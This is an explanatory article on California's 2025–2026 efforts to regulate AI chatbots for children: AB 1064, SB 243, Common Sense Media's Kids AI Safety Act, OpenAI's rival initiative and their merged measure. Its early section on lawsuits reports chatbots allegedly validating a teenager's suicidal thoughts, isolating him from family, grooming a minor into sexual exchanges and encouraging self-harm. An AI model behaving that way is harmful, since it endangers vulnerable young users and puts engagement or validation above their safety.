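# The California Kids AI Safety Act: Common Sense Media's 2025 ballot initiative on AI and children

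## Why did Common Sense Media take AI and children to the ballot?

The California Kids AI Safety Act was a proposed state law that James P. Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed on 22 October 2025 for the November 2026 ballot. It would have kept some AI products, including certain companion chatbots, away from under-18s, put others under a state system of risk ratings and audits, and let harmed children sue. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced a joint measure with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had filed a rival initiative. Neither the Act nor the joint measure reached the ballot, but in September 2026 California enacted a children's chatbot law, SB 1119, through the Legislature.

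Common Sense Media is a San Francisco nonprofit that publishes ratings and research on children's media for parents and schools. Steyer founded and runs it. The group also sponsors bills, which in Sacramento means promoting, and often helping to write, legislation that a legislator carries as author.

### Teenagers, companion chatbots and the lawsuits

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship with its user. Some companies sell these systems as friends or romantic partners, but general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT can behave in much the same way, and much of the later argument was about that overlap. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. About a third of users reported bad experiences,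 such as discomfort with something the chatbot did. The paper also cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using one companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. Surveys like these can measure how many young people use the products, but not how often the products cause serious harm.

Lawsuits supplied the evidence that moved lawmakers. The best-known case concerned Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. In their *Complaint*, Raine and Raine (2025) pleaded wrongful death, negligence and defective product design. They alleged that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him advice on methods. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but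 did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denied blame in its court answer. According to the family's lawyer, whom Metz quoted for Bloomberg, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among those in the proceeding.

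In an earlier suit, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the companion service Character.AI, over the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. She alleges that a chatbot groomed him and drew him into sexualised exchanges. In Texas, the parents of a 17-year-old with autism allege that a chatbot encouraged him to cut himself and, when he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Press reports of chatbots from Meta and other companies engaging in sexual role play with minors added to the alarm.

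### How AB 1064 shrank

The bill behind the initiative, AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, is six months older than the Raine suit, and it began as something much wider than a chatbot bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 20 February 2025, and Common Sense Media (2025) announced its sponsorship the same day. The first text, the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), would have created a nine-member standards board inside state government. The board's task was to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm to children against a product's benefits and to define four levels of risk:

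- **Prohibited:** the likely harms outweigh the benefits. Chatbots offering companionship and likely to create an ongoing emotional attachment fell here, as did social scoring of children and AI that detects their emotions.
- **High:** the benefits may outweigh the harms, as with AI that grades or disciplines pupils or targets advertising at children.
- **Moderate:** the benefits convincingly outweigh the harms.
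- **Low:** few foreseeable harms, if any.

Developers would have had to register their products, label them, assess their risks and submit to independent audits. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation, and harmed children could have sued.

In the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Bauer-Kahan accepted cuts that Common Sense Media and its ally Fairplay attributed to the state's shortage of money. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) shows that the board and the four levels were gone by late August. The bill now banned a fixed list of "covered products" intended for children: companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, and systems that collected children's biometric data, gave them social scores, read their emotions or scraped their faces from the internet. It also barred developers from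 knowingly or recklessly training these products on children's personal information. Industry groups objected that nobody can review every item in data gathered from the open web.

The last Senate amendments, in September, removed everything except companion chatbots. What remained was one central rule, which CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025) reproduces along with the earlier drafts. An operator could not offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six things:

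1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
2. offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
3. encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
5. putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
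6. optimising for engagement at the expense of the other five safeguards.

The Attorney General would have had to show only that an operator had given children access to a chatbot that could foreseeably misbehave in a listed way, not that the chatbot had harmed anyone. A family suing for damages would have had to prove actual harm. Until 2027, the rule would have covered only users the operator actually knew to be children. After that, it would have covered everyone the operator had not reasonably determined to be an adult.

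### Who fought over it

Pediatricians and child psychiatrists' associations backed the bill alongside Common Sense Media. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it. So did lobbyists for OpenAI, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*.

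The opponents' best argument concerned the fifth item on the list. CCIA's coalition asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. The coalition also pointed out in its letter that ordinary weight-loss advice could count as encouragement to a user with an eating disorder the system didn't know about. It argued that companies facing lawsuits over such judgments would shut minors out of general-purpose AI, including tutors and translation tools.

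In *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) reviewed the disclosure filings. In the first half of 2025, Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California. CCIA reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups, reported $40,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000. These totals cover many bills and end before the busiest months. The startup coalition also spent more than $50,000 on digital advertisements about California politics, and over two dozen of these ads attacked AB 1064 as a threat to classrooms.

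The bill passed the Legislature despite the lobbying. The Assembly passed the earlier version 59–12 in June. In September, the Senate passed the final version 31–6 and the Assembly agreed to it 60–8, with three members switching from no to yes. Both September votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### The veto, and the law Newsom signed instead

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. He gave his reasons in a message printed in full in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), although some press accounts described the veto as unexplained. He supported the bill's aim and called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent". But he objected that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, when adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill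 the following year.

Newsom's concern about the definition's breadth had some basis. Legislative staff had written that it covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, including the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case. It is also hard to see how an operator could show that a system able to produce almost any sentence was *not foreseeably capable* of producing a harmful one. But a chatbot had to meet all three parts of the definition: it remembered the user in order to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted emotional questions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. On a plain reading, a company could have escaped the rule by giving minors a version that never asked the emotional questions. Newsom did not discuss that option. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, thought the definition would catch nearly every AI tool, which seems inconsistent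 with the three-part test. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, may not have been much troubled by a ban on dedicated companion products, since CalMatters (2026) reported that it considers them too dangerous for minors.

Newsom pointed to SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's companion chatbot bill, which he had just signed. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and mainly requires notices and procedures. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures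 against sexual content. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

The sexual-content clause is narrower than Newsom's summary. It covers visual material and chatbots "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. Erotic role play in text, which was at issue in the Setzer case, does not clearly fit either category.

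SB 243 includes a private right of action, so injured people can sue without waiting for the state. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. AB 1064 offered families punitive damages but no guaranteed minimum, so SB 243, though milder, may be easier to use in this respect.

Common Sense Media had supported SB 243. It withdrew its support days before the final vote, as did the state's pediatricians, after amendments removed third-party audits and exempted some video games and smart speakers. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the recent amendments. Several industry groups had come to support SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064.

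In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Steyer blamed the veto on "tremendous pressure" from technology companies and did not address the argument about a total ban. The release described a multimillion-dollar campaign. Filings for the first half of the year show much less spending than that, though later spending may have closed the gap. Steyer said that day that he planned to strengthen the bill and take it back to the Legislature in 2026, but nine days later he filed an initiative.

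### The ballot route

The clearest advantage of an initiative was that the governor could not veto it. Polling also gave supporters some reason to think voters would accept what Newsom had refused. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* cites a survey in which 72–79% of respondents, depending on the kind of advice involved, wanted AI companies held liable for what their chatbots say. However, the question was about liability in general, and campaign advertising can change such results considerably. Supporters announced an initial $1 million for the campaign.

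Steyer chose an initiative statute, which creates ordinary law rather than amending the state constitution. The proponent files a text with the Attorney General and may amend it during a 30-day public comment period. The state's Legislative Analyst reviews the likely costs, and the Attorney General then writes the official title and summary that must appear on every petition. These steps ended on 26 December 2025, when Steyer could begin collecting signatures for the Kids AI Safety Act, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2025). He needed 546,651 valid signatures, equal to 5% of the votes cast for governor at the last election. A measure that qualifies becomes law if a simple majority votes for it.

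An initiative's wording is fixed once petitions circulate, so opponents cannot narrow it in committee as they did with AB 1064, but the drafters cannot correct their mistakes either. If it passes, the California constitution requires legislators to get voters' approval for any amendment, unless the initiative permits amendment without it.

Steyer had already filed a ballot initiative on social media, 23-0035, in December 2023. The amended text, Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Initiative to Protect California Kids Online* (2024), would have applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue. A platform that injured a child through lack of ordinary care would have owed either $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages. The amendment, dated the day before public comment closed, raised the penalty per violation from $1,000 to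 $5,000 and removed "knowingly" from the liability clause. Steyer was cleared to gather signatures in February 2024 but submitted none by the August deadline, according to Ballotpedia's *California Social Media Company Penalties for Child Harm Initiative (2026)*.

The damages amounts in 23-0035 later reappeared in AB 2, a social media bill that the California Legislature considered in 2025, and in the Kids AI Safety Act. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025) describes the Act's award as $5,000 per violation, capped at $1 million per child, or triple damages if greater. Because the two initiatives share a proponent and these figures, 23-0035 was almost certainly the model for the Act's damages clause. For chatbot rules, risk levels and audits, which 23-0035 lacked, the new initiative drew on AB 1064, including parts that Bauer-Kahan had given up before the bill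 reached Newsom.

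## What would the Kids AI Safety Act have required?

Steyer filed the initiative's original text on 22 October 2025 and later replaced it with Amendment 1. The Legislative Analyst reviewed the amended version in December, and only that version could have gone to voters. MultiState summarised the original soon after the filing, while the official documents describe the amendment. The two accounts agree on most points.

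### Which products it would have covered

Most of the Act's duties applied to "covered products". The Legislative Analyst's Office describes these as AI products intended for use by children, used to process children's personal information, or applied directly to children. The California Attorney General's official title and summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), refers instead to products "likely to be used by children". General-purpose chatbots fit the second wording better, because many children use them even though they aren't designed for children. They probably fell within the Act either way, because they process whatever personal details a child types in. The state Department of Justice would have decided by regulation exactly which products were covered.

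The October text defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship with a user", asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and met other requirements. The final version of AB 1064 had used nearly the same definition, as summarised in Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*. Both texts excluded some systems, including customer service bots in AB 1064.

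Amendment 1 dropped two exclusions that appear in SB 243, one for video game chatbots that discuss only the game and one for stand-alone voice assistants that don't maintain a relationship from one conversation to the next. A smart speaker that sets timers and keeps no memory of the user still would not have counted as a companion chatbot, because it simulates no relationship. But a game character that simulates a friendship with a child over many sessions, while discussing only the game, is exempt from SB 243 and could have fallen under the Act.

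### What it would have banned

No business could have offered under-18s a covered product that posed an "unacceptable risk". The Act itself put four kinds of product in that category:

- companion chatbots capable of certain harmful conduct;
- systems that collect or process a child's biometric data, such as fingerprints or facial structure;
- systems that assess a child's emotional state, outside a limited medical context;
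- systems that scrape images of children's faces from the internet or surveillance footage without a parent's consent.

The October text would also have banned products that give children social scores, according to MultiState. The Legislative Analyst's review of the amendment does not mention such products.

For chatbots, the harmful conduct included encouraging self-harm, violence, illegal activity or sexually explicit interactions, discouraging a child from seeking professional help, and putting "mirroring" or validation of the child ahead of the child's safety. AB 1064 had gone further and also forbidden chatbots to put validation ahead of factual accuracy. If MultiState's paraphrase is exact, the drafters cut the accuracy rule. That would answer most of the industry's Santa Claus objection, because a chatbot that plays along about Santa may be inaccurate but doesn't endanger the child.

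The biometric ban could have caused practical problems. AB 1064's April 2025 text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1064 Compare Versions* (2025), let a product confirm a child's identity, with a parent's consent, to unlock a device or admit the child to a school. The Legislative Analyst mentions no such exception in the Act. Without one, the ban might have covered face recognition on a 15-year-old's phone. It might also have stopped companies from estimating users' ages from photographs, which is one way to keep children off products they aren't supposed to use.

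### Ratings, audits and labels

The Department of Justice would have sorted covered products into four levels of risk: low, moderate, high and unacceptable. Under its regulations, the department would have considered factors such as the content a child might see and the product's potential influence on emotions or behaviour. According to MultiState, high-risk products in the October text included those that affect educational outcomes and those that target advertising at children.

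Under the Act's "Child AI Safety Audit Mandate", a company selling schools an AI program for marking essays would have had to register the program with the department, pay a fee and display a label showing the risk level. The program would probably have been rated high risk because marking affects educational outcomes, so it would have needed one assessment before release and another afterwards. An independent auditor, certified by the department, would have evaluated its safety and sent the findings to the state. A public database would then have included a summary of the audit and any complaints from third parties.

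Legislators had repeatedly refused to require such audits. In 2025 they cut them from AB 1064 and SB 243, and *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) points out that they also cut them from SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. Supporters of the initiative pointed to the history of social media. Steyer said in SecurityBrief's *California proposes strict AI safety rules to protect children* (2025) that social media companies had "used our kids as guinea pigs", and Vivek Murthy, a former US Surgeon General, made a similar comparison. The comparison supports testing products before children use them, but it is less useful for judging whether a state department could have assessed AI products as fast as companies release them.

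### Data, phones and lessons

State law already requires businesses to get explicit consent before they sell or share the personal information of anyone under 16. Parents decide for children under 13. The Act would have extended this requirement to 16- and 17-year-olds, who could have consented without a parent. The Legislative Analyst's account shows that this provision was a consent rule, although Cease and colleagues describe it as a ban on selling children's data. The October text also required consent before a company trained AI models on what child users typed. Neither official summary of Amendment 1 mentions training, so the drafters may have dropped that requirement.

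Schools would have had until 1 July 2027 to prohibit students from using internet-enabled devices, which the California Attorney General's summary lists as personal smartphones, smartwatches and tablets. Existing law gave schools until July 2026 to adopt a policy that limits or prohibits smartphones, so those that only limited them would have had to go further. The Act would have allowed exceptions in specified circumstances and required at least one way for parents to reach their children. The official summaries don't make clear whether the ban covered lunch and breaks. The Legislative Analyst uses both "instructional time" and "school time", while the Attorney General's summary uses "at school". CalMatters reported that the later joint measure with OpenAI dropped both the device ban and the bar on sexually explicit chatbots.

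The provision on AI literacy was modest. California's Instructional Quality Commission, which advises the State Board of Education on what schools teach, already had to consider adding AI literacy to the mathematics, science and history-social science frameworks at their next revision. The Act would have required the commission to review that content and recommend changes every three years, and the board to post the approved material online for free.

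### Penalties and damages

The Department of Justice could have sought $25,000 for each violation of the product ban or the audit rules, plus legal fees.

Children who suffered actual harm, including serious injury or death, could have sued for themselves or through a parent. Their award could have included the greater of two amounts: $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages. For *n* violations and actual damages *D*, that is:

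award = the greater of (a) $5,000 × *n*, up to $1 million, and (b) 3 × *D*

If a chatbot broke the rules 60 times with one girl, and her family proved $40,000 in treatment costs and suffering, she would receive the per-violation amount of $300,000, because triple damages would be only $120,000. If the same 60 violations left her with lasting injuries worth $500,000, she would instead receive triple damages of $1.5 million. The $1 million cap, which a company would reach at 200 violations, applies only to the per-violation amount, so triple damages would always be larger when actual damages exceed about $333,000.

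In the worst cases, then, the award would usually have been triple the actual damages. The per-violation amount would have helped families who had suffered real harm but small financial losses, and who might otherwise have struggled to find a lawyer. How much they received would have depended heavily on how a court counted violations, and the Legislative Analyst's review gives no rule for that. One long conversation might approach the cap if each harmful message counted as a violation, but would bring $5,000 if offering the chatbot to a child counted as a single violation.

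Courts could have added legal fees and other damages. Families could also have claimed under SB 243, because the Act's damages would have been in addition to any other remedy.

The same formula applied to AI and social media companies that failed to take appropriate steps to avoid injuring under-18s, a clause similar in spirit to Steyer's earlier social media initiative. On this wording, a company whose video app had no chatbot could have faced a claim over what the app recommended to a 14-year-old. This clause gave a much larger part of the technology industry a reason to oppose the measure.

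### What came from AB 1064

The drafters took the chatbot ban from the final version of AB 1064 and the oversight system from an early version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analysed the bill in April 2025, described that system as modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which also has four risk categories. The drafters also replaced the bill's term "prohibited risk" with the EU act's term, "unacceptable risk".

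| | AB 1064, April 2025 | AB 1064 as vetoed | Kids AI Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Ban if they could foreseeably offer therapy, cause harmful attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behaviour | Ban unless "not foreseeably capable" of six listed things | Ban if capable of listed conduct |
| Biometric data, emotion assessment, face scraping | Ban, with exceptions | None | Ban, with some exceptions |
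| Risk levels, audits, labels, public registry | Yes, under a nine-member board | None | Yes, under the Department of Justice |
| Damages for a harmed child | Actual and punitive | Actual and punitive | Greater of $5,000 per violation (capped) or triple damages |
| Liability of social media companies | None | None | Yes |
| Data sales, school devices, AI literacy | None | None | Yes |

The Act would have moved oversight from a board to the Department of Justice, which avoided creating a new agency but concentrated power in one department. Under the April bill, the board wrote the rules and referred violations to the Attorney General, who decided whether to sue. The Attorney General's department would have done all of this under the Act, writing the rules, certifying the auditors and bringing the cases. The penalties it won would have gone into a new Children's AI Safety Fund, to be used first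 to cover enforcement costs, including the department's own.

### What it would have cost the state

In a joint letter, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) and the state's Director of Finance estimated that regulation and court cases could cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Curriculum reviews would add a few hundred thousand to a couple of million dollars. The letter does not estimate schools' costs for the device ban, or the tax revenue the state might lose if technology companies earned less or employed fewer people in California.

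Some or all of the regulatory, court and education costs would have come back through fees and penalties. Both went into the Children's AI Safety Fund, which would have paid, in order, for:

1. enforcement by the courts and the Department of Justice;
2. the AI literacy reviews;
3. the school device policy;
4. grants to protect children and prepare them to use AI safely.

Registration fees are a fairly dependable source of money, since the department could have set them to cover its regulatory work. Penalty income is undependable because it varies with how many cases the state brings and wins. Families would have kept any damages they won, so private lawsuits would have added to the courts' workload without adding money to the fund. In April 2025, AB 1064 had also included registration fees and a fund, but Bauer-Kahan still had to give up the bill's board when money was short.

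### Would it have banned ordinary chatbots for minors?

Newsom's main objection to AB 1064 also applied to the Act, because the Act's chatbot ban likewise depended on what a product was *capable* of. The Legislative Analyst and the Director of Finance, who had no stake in the campaign, said companies' possible responses to the Act included limiting some AI features or restricting use by under-18s.

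Supporters had a better reply than they did for AB 1064, because the Act had three risk levels below the banned one, while the vetoed bill had nothing between a ban and no regulation. As under the bill, a version without unprompted emotional questions would have escaped the ban, assuming Amendment 1 kept that part of the October definition. Under the Act, that version would still have been rated and audited like any other covered product.

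The capability test still fits badly with the rest of the Act. Certified auditors could have measured how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm when a simulated child raised the subject, and the state could have set a maximum rate. As the Legislative Analyst described it, the ban instead depended on whether a chatbot could encourage self-harm at all. A cautious company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation and private lawsuits might reasonably have decided that serving teenagers was not worth the risk. This is a strong objection to the clause, but a rule based on measured behaviour would have answered most of it.

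### Would it have survived in court?

MultiState expected a free-speech challenge to the Act under the First Amendment. Laws on children's online safety often face such challenges, and in 2025 a federal judge blocked a California law against AI-generated deepfakes in elections. That ruling is a weak guide to how a court would have treated the Act, because it concerned political speech rather than the content companies' products give minors.

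The chatbot ban was still vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it singled out chatbots by what they might say. Its limits on sexual content for minors would probably have been easier to defend than its rule on validation, which covers much ordinary, lawful conversation. Companies could also have objected that the risk labels forced them to publish the state's opinion of their products. The consent rule for data sales and the school device ban seem safer because they regulate business practices and classrooms. Voter approval would not have helped, since courts hold initiatives to the same constitutional standard as bills.

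### Could anyone have fixed it later?

The Act was written in 2025 but would not have become law until 2027. By then, its definitions might have been a poor fit for the AI products in use. MultiState considered this delay a general weakness of regulating AI by ballot initiative.

The Act would have left much of the detail, including the criteria for covered products and risk levels, to regulations, which the Department of Justice could have revised without changing the statute. Legislators could also have amended the statute by a simple majority vote with the governor's signature (Ballotpedia, *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2025).

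Because amending the Act would have taken only a simple majority, legislators could have repaired the capability test quickly, but the companies that had lobbied against AB 1064 could also have lobbied them to weaken the Act. The Act was better protected against competing ballot measures. Ballotpedia reports a clause on conflicting measures that would apparently have cancelled any other AI safety measure that passed with fewer votes.

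## How did OpenAI's rival measure and the merged measure differ from it?

OpenAI filed a competing measure on 5 December 2025, three weeks before Steyer could begin collecting signatures for the Kids AI Safety Act. Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, submitted it on the company's behalf, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. About five weeks later, OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to back a single merged measure, formally titled the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It went well beyond OpenAI's first proposal but left out the Kids AI Safety Act's product bans and its new right for harmed children to sue.

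### OpenAI's measure

The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) proposed provisions that California had already adopted in SB 243, including notices to users, a suicide and self-harm protocol, annual reports and a private right of action. Its extra protections for minors applied only to users the operator knew to be minors, and it required no age checks or audits.

SB 243 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026 anyway. In the measure's opening findings, Hiltachk wrote that voters needed to protect the law from "opponents of AI" who had tried to block it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Kids AI Safety Act, which would have widened SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and let families bring claims under both laws.

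The main changes were in the general provisions at the end of OpenAI's measure. Legislators can amend SB 243 by a simple majority, but amending OpenAI's measure would have required a two-thirds vote in each house and the governor's signature, and any amendment would have had to "further the purposes" of the measure. This would have made a fairly mild law much harder to tighten. Legislators could probably still have passed separate chatbot laws, because the measure's duties applied in addition to those in other laws, but companies could have argued in court that a new law indirectly amended the initiative.

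### Why the conflict clauses pushed both sides to bargain

The other important provision was a conflict clause that named the Kids AI Safety Act. If voters approved both measures, the one with more yes votes would take effect and the other would be void. Ballotpedia and CalMatters reported that the Act had a similar clause.

If 62% of voters had approved the Act and 65% had approved OpenAI's measure, California would have kept roughly the chatbot law it already had. The Act's audits, damages and school device ban would all have been void, even though OpenAI's measure had nothing to do with schools.

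This was a serious threat to Common Sense Media. Voters worried about children and AI might well have approved both measures, so OpenAI needed only to win slightly more votes than the Act, not to persuade anyone to reject it. Its proposal was also milder, and fewer groups had reason to oppose it. According to CalMatters, critics called the filing manipulative and said OpenAI had designed it to block stronger protections.

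OpenAI also had reasons to settle. If the Act had won more votes than the company's own measure, the measure it had paid for would have been void, and OpenAI would have faced penalties of $25,000 per violation and a new kind of lawsuit by families. Attacking the Act in advertisements might also have turned voters against both proposals.

### How the two measures became one

On 8 January 2026, OpenAI's lawyers filed the compromise as an amendment to the company's own initiative, number 25-0036. State rules allowed them to replace the text as long as the new version was "reasonably germane" to the original subject. They probably used OpenAI's initiative because the Attorney General had already issued the title and summary for the Kids AI Safety Act, so its text could no longer change.

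When the two organisations announced the deal the next day, Common Sense Media described itself as the measure's author. "We wrote this initiative to protect kids, and we welcome OpenAI's full support," Steyer said. The legal proponent, however, was OpenAI's lawyer, and the filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), has elements of both sides' measures. Its independent audits resemble the Act's. Its two-thirds rule matches the one in OpenAI's December filing word for word, as does its conflict clause, apart from the mention of the Act.

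The California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels the merged measure an initiative statute, and it would have amended only the Business and Professions Code. It needed 546,651 signatures, the same number as the Act. CalMatters mistakenly reported that it would amend the state constitution and need 874,641 signatures, the number for a constitutional amendment. Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected to the measure partly because he also thought it would amend the constitution. His underlying worry, that the law would be hard to revise, still applied because of the two-thirds rule. He called the merger a significant breakthrough but wanted the Legislature to handle the issue.

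Steyer said he wanted to avoid confusing voters with competing measures. He also told KQED that his group's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of every party. In Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, he called a quick law from the Legislature the ideal outcome because it would "save us a lot of money". So even on the day he announced it, the ballot measure was partly a way to pressure legislators.

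Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers, and that this kind of trust was important to OpenAI's "societal license" to operate. He hoped other states would copy the measure. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits, which gave it an interest in how any new right to sue was written. The two organisations had already worked together on AI guidelines and teaching materials.

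OpenAI pledged $10 million to advance the merged measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Ballotpedia found that petition drives in California in 2024 cost an average of $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, qualifying the merged measure would have cost about $8.2 million, so the pledge could have paid for the petition but left little for a campaign afterwards. The pledge was still ten times the $1 million that supporters had initially announced for the Act.

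### What the merged measure would have required

The merged measure covered publicly available AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation. Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT as an example. Unlike the Act, the merged measure did not cover essay-marking software, emotion recognition or social media. But its main duties applied to general-purpose chatbots whether or not they counted as companions, which avoided the argument over AB 1064's definition.

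**Age assurance.** Companies would have had to use technology that estimates whether a user is a child. If the software flagged a user as a minor, the company could have treated them as an adult only if it actually knew they were 18 or older. Entering a false birth date would probably not have been enough. When a company couldn't estimate a user's age, it would have had to apply protective settings. Companies could also have relied on age signals from app stores and operating systems, which another state law requires from January 2027. These rules would have gone further than SB 243, which relies on what the operator already knows.

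Each year, companies would have had to assess foreseeable risks of "severe harm" to children, take proportionate steps against them and publish a child safety policy.

**Parental controls and alerts.** Parents with linked accounts could have set time limits, switched off the chatbot's memory, kept their child's data out of training and blocked access for children under 13. The company would also have had to notify a linked parent if its system determined that the child faced a material risk of severe harm, unless it had a reasonable basis to believe that telling the parent was against the child's interests. That exception makes sense if, for example, a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her. Parents who had not linked an account would have received no alert.

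Companies would have had to take reasonable steps to protect child users from content that encourages eating disorders or dangerous stunts, and from graphic violence or explicit sexual content unsuitable for their stage of development.

**Manipulation.** Companies would have had to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human or conscious, isolating children from friends and family, encouraging them to keep secrets from parents, discouraging breaks, or asking for gifts to keep the relationship going.

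The sponsors said the measure would prevent simulated romantic relationships with children, but its text covers romantic role play only if it involves sexually explicit content, instructs the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interferes with the child's real relationships. A chatbot could still have played a 13-year-old's boyfriend if the role play did none of these things. The clause does cover text-based erotic role play, which SB 243 does not clearly cover.

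The clause also has a drafting problem, because it lists all the manipulative behaviour as examples of statements that would make a child think the chatbot is human. Encouraging a child to drop her friends is harmful even if she knows she is talking to software, but a company could have argued that the clause didn't apply then.

**Advertising and data.** Companies would have needed verifiable parental consent to sell or share a child's personal information. This was stricter than Steyer's original text, which would have let 13- to 17-year-olds consent for themselves. The advertising ban covered only "cross-context behavioral advertising", which California privacy law defines by a person's activity on other companies' sites and services. A chatbot company could apparently still have chosen advertisements for a child based on what the child typed into its own chatbot.

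**Audits.** An independent auditor would have tested each system every year at the company's expense, using test accounts instead of real children's conversations. The company would have sent the auditor's report to the Attorney General. Audits could not have begun until at least 180 days after the Attorney General adopted regulations for them, and the text set no deadline for those regulations.

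*A.G. File No. 2025-036* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) estimated the state's costs at millions to tens of millions of dollars a year. The earlier estimate for regulating and enforcing the Act was tens of millions.

| | Kids AI Safety Act | OpenAI's measure | Merged measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright product bans | Four kinds of product, including companion chatbots capable of listed harms | None | None |
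| Who may sue | The state and harmed children | Injured users | The Attorney General for the new duties; injured users for SB 243's duties |
| State penalties per violation | $25,000 | None | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information |
| Public access to audits | Summaries in a public database | No audits | Full reports confidential; high-level summaries published |
| School device ban | Yes | No | No |
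| Later amendment by legislators | Simple majority | Two-thirds, and only to further the measure's purposes | Two-thirds, and only to further the measure's purposes |

The biggest change was that the merged measure replaced the Act's bans with a duty to take reasonable precautions. Under the Act, a companion chatbot *capable* of encouraging self-harm would have been illegal for minors. Under the merged measure, a company that tested its chatbot, filtered its output and still had an occasional failure could have argued that it had met its duty. This change addressed Newsom's objection to AB 1064, since companies would have had much less reason to shut teenagers out. It would also have weakened protection for children if courts or the Attorney General accepted modest precautions as reasonable.

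The size of the penalties would have depended on how courts counted violations, as under the Act. A company that failed to offer time limits might have owed $1,000 if courts counted a single violation, or $100 million if they counted one for each of 100,000 affected children's accounts.

### The critics' letter, tested against the text

On 4 February 2026, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) sent a letter to the chairs of four legislative committees, including Bauer-Kahan. The eight signers came from child safety and technology policy groups, including the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, Tech Oversight California, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Children Now. They argued that the merged measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections, and asked the chairs to examine it closely. Some of their criticisms are right, but several are based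 on misreadings of the text.

The measure defined **severe harm** as serious bodily injury resulting from self-harm, a suicide or suicide attempt, or violent threats. Bennett and colleagues objected, correctly, that this leaves out mental and emotional distress. The omission matters because the definition governed the risk assessments, the steps companies had to take in response and the alerts to parents. None of these would have covered a chatbot that drove a teenager into severe depression without physical injury.

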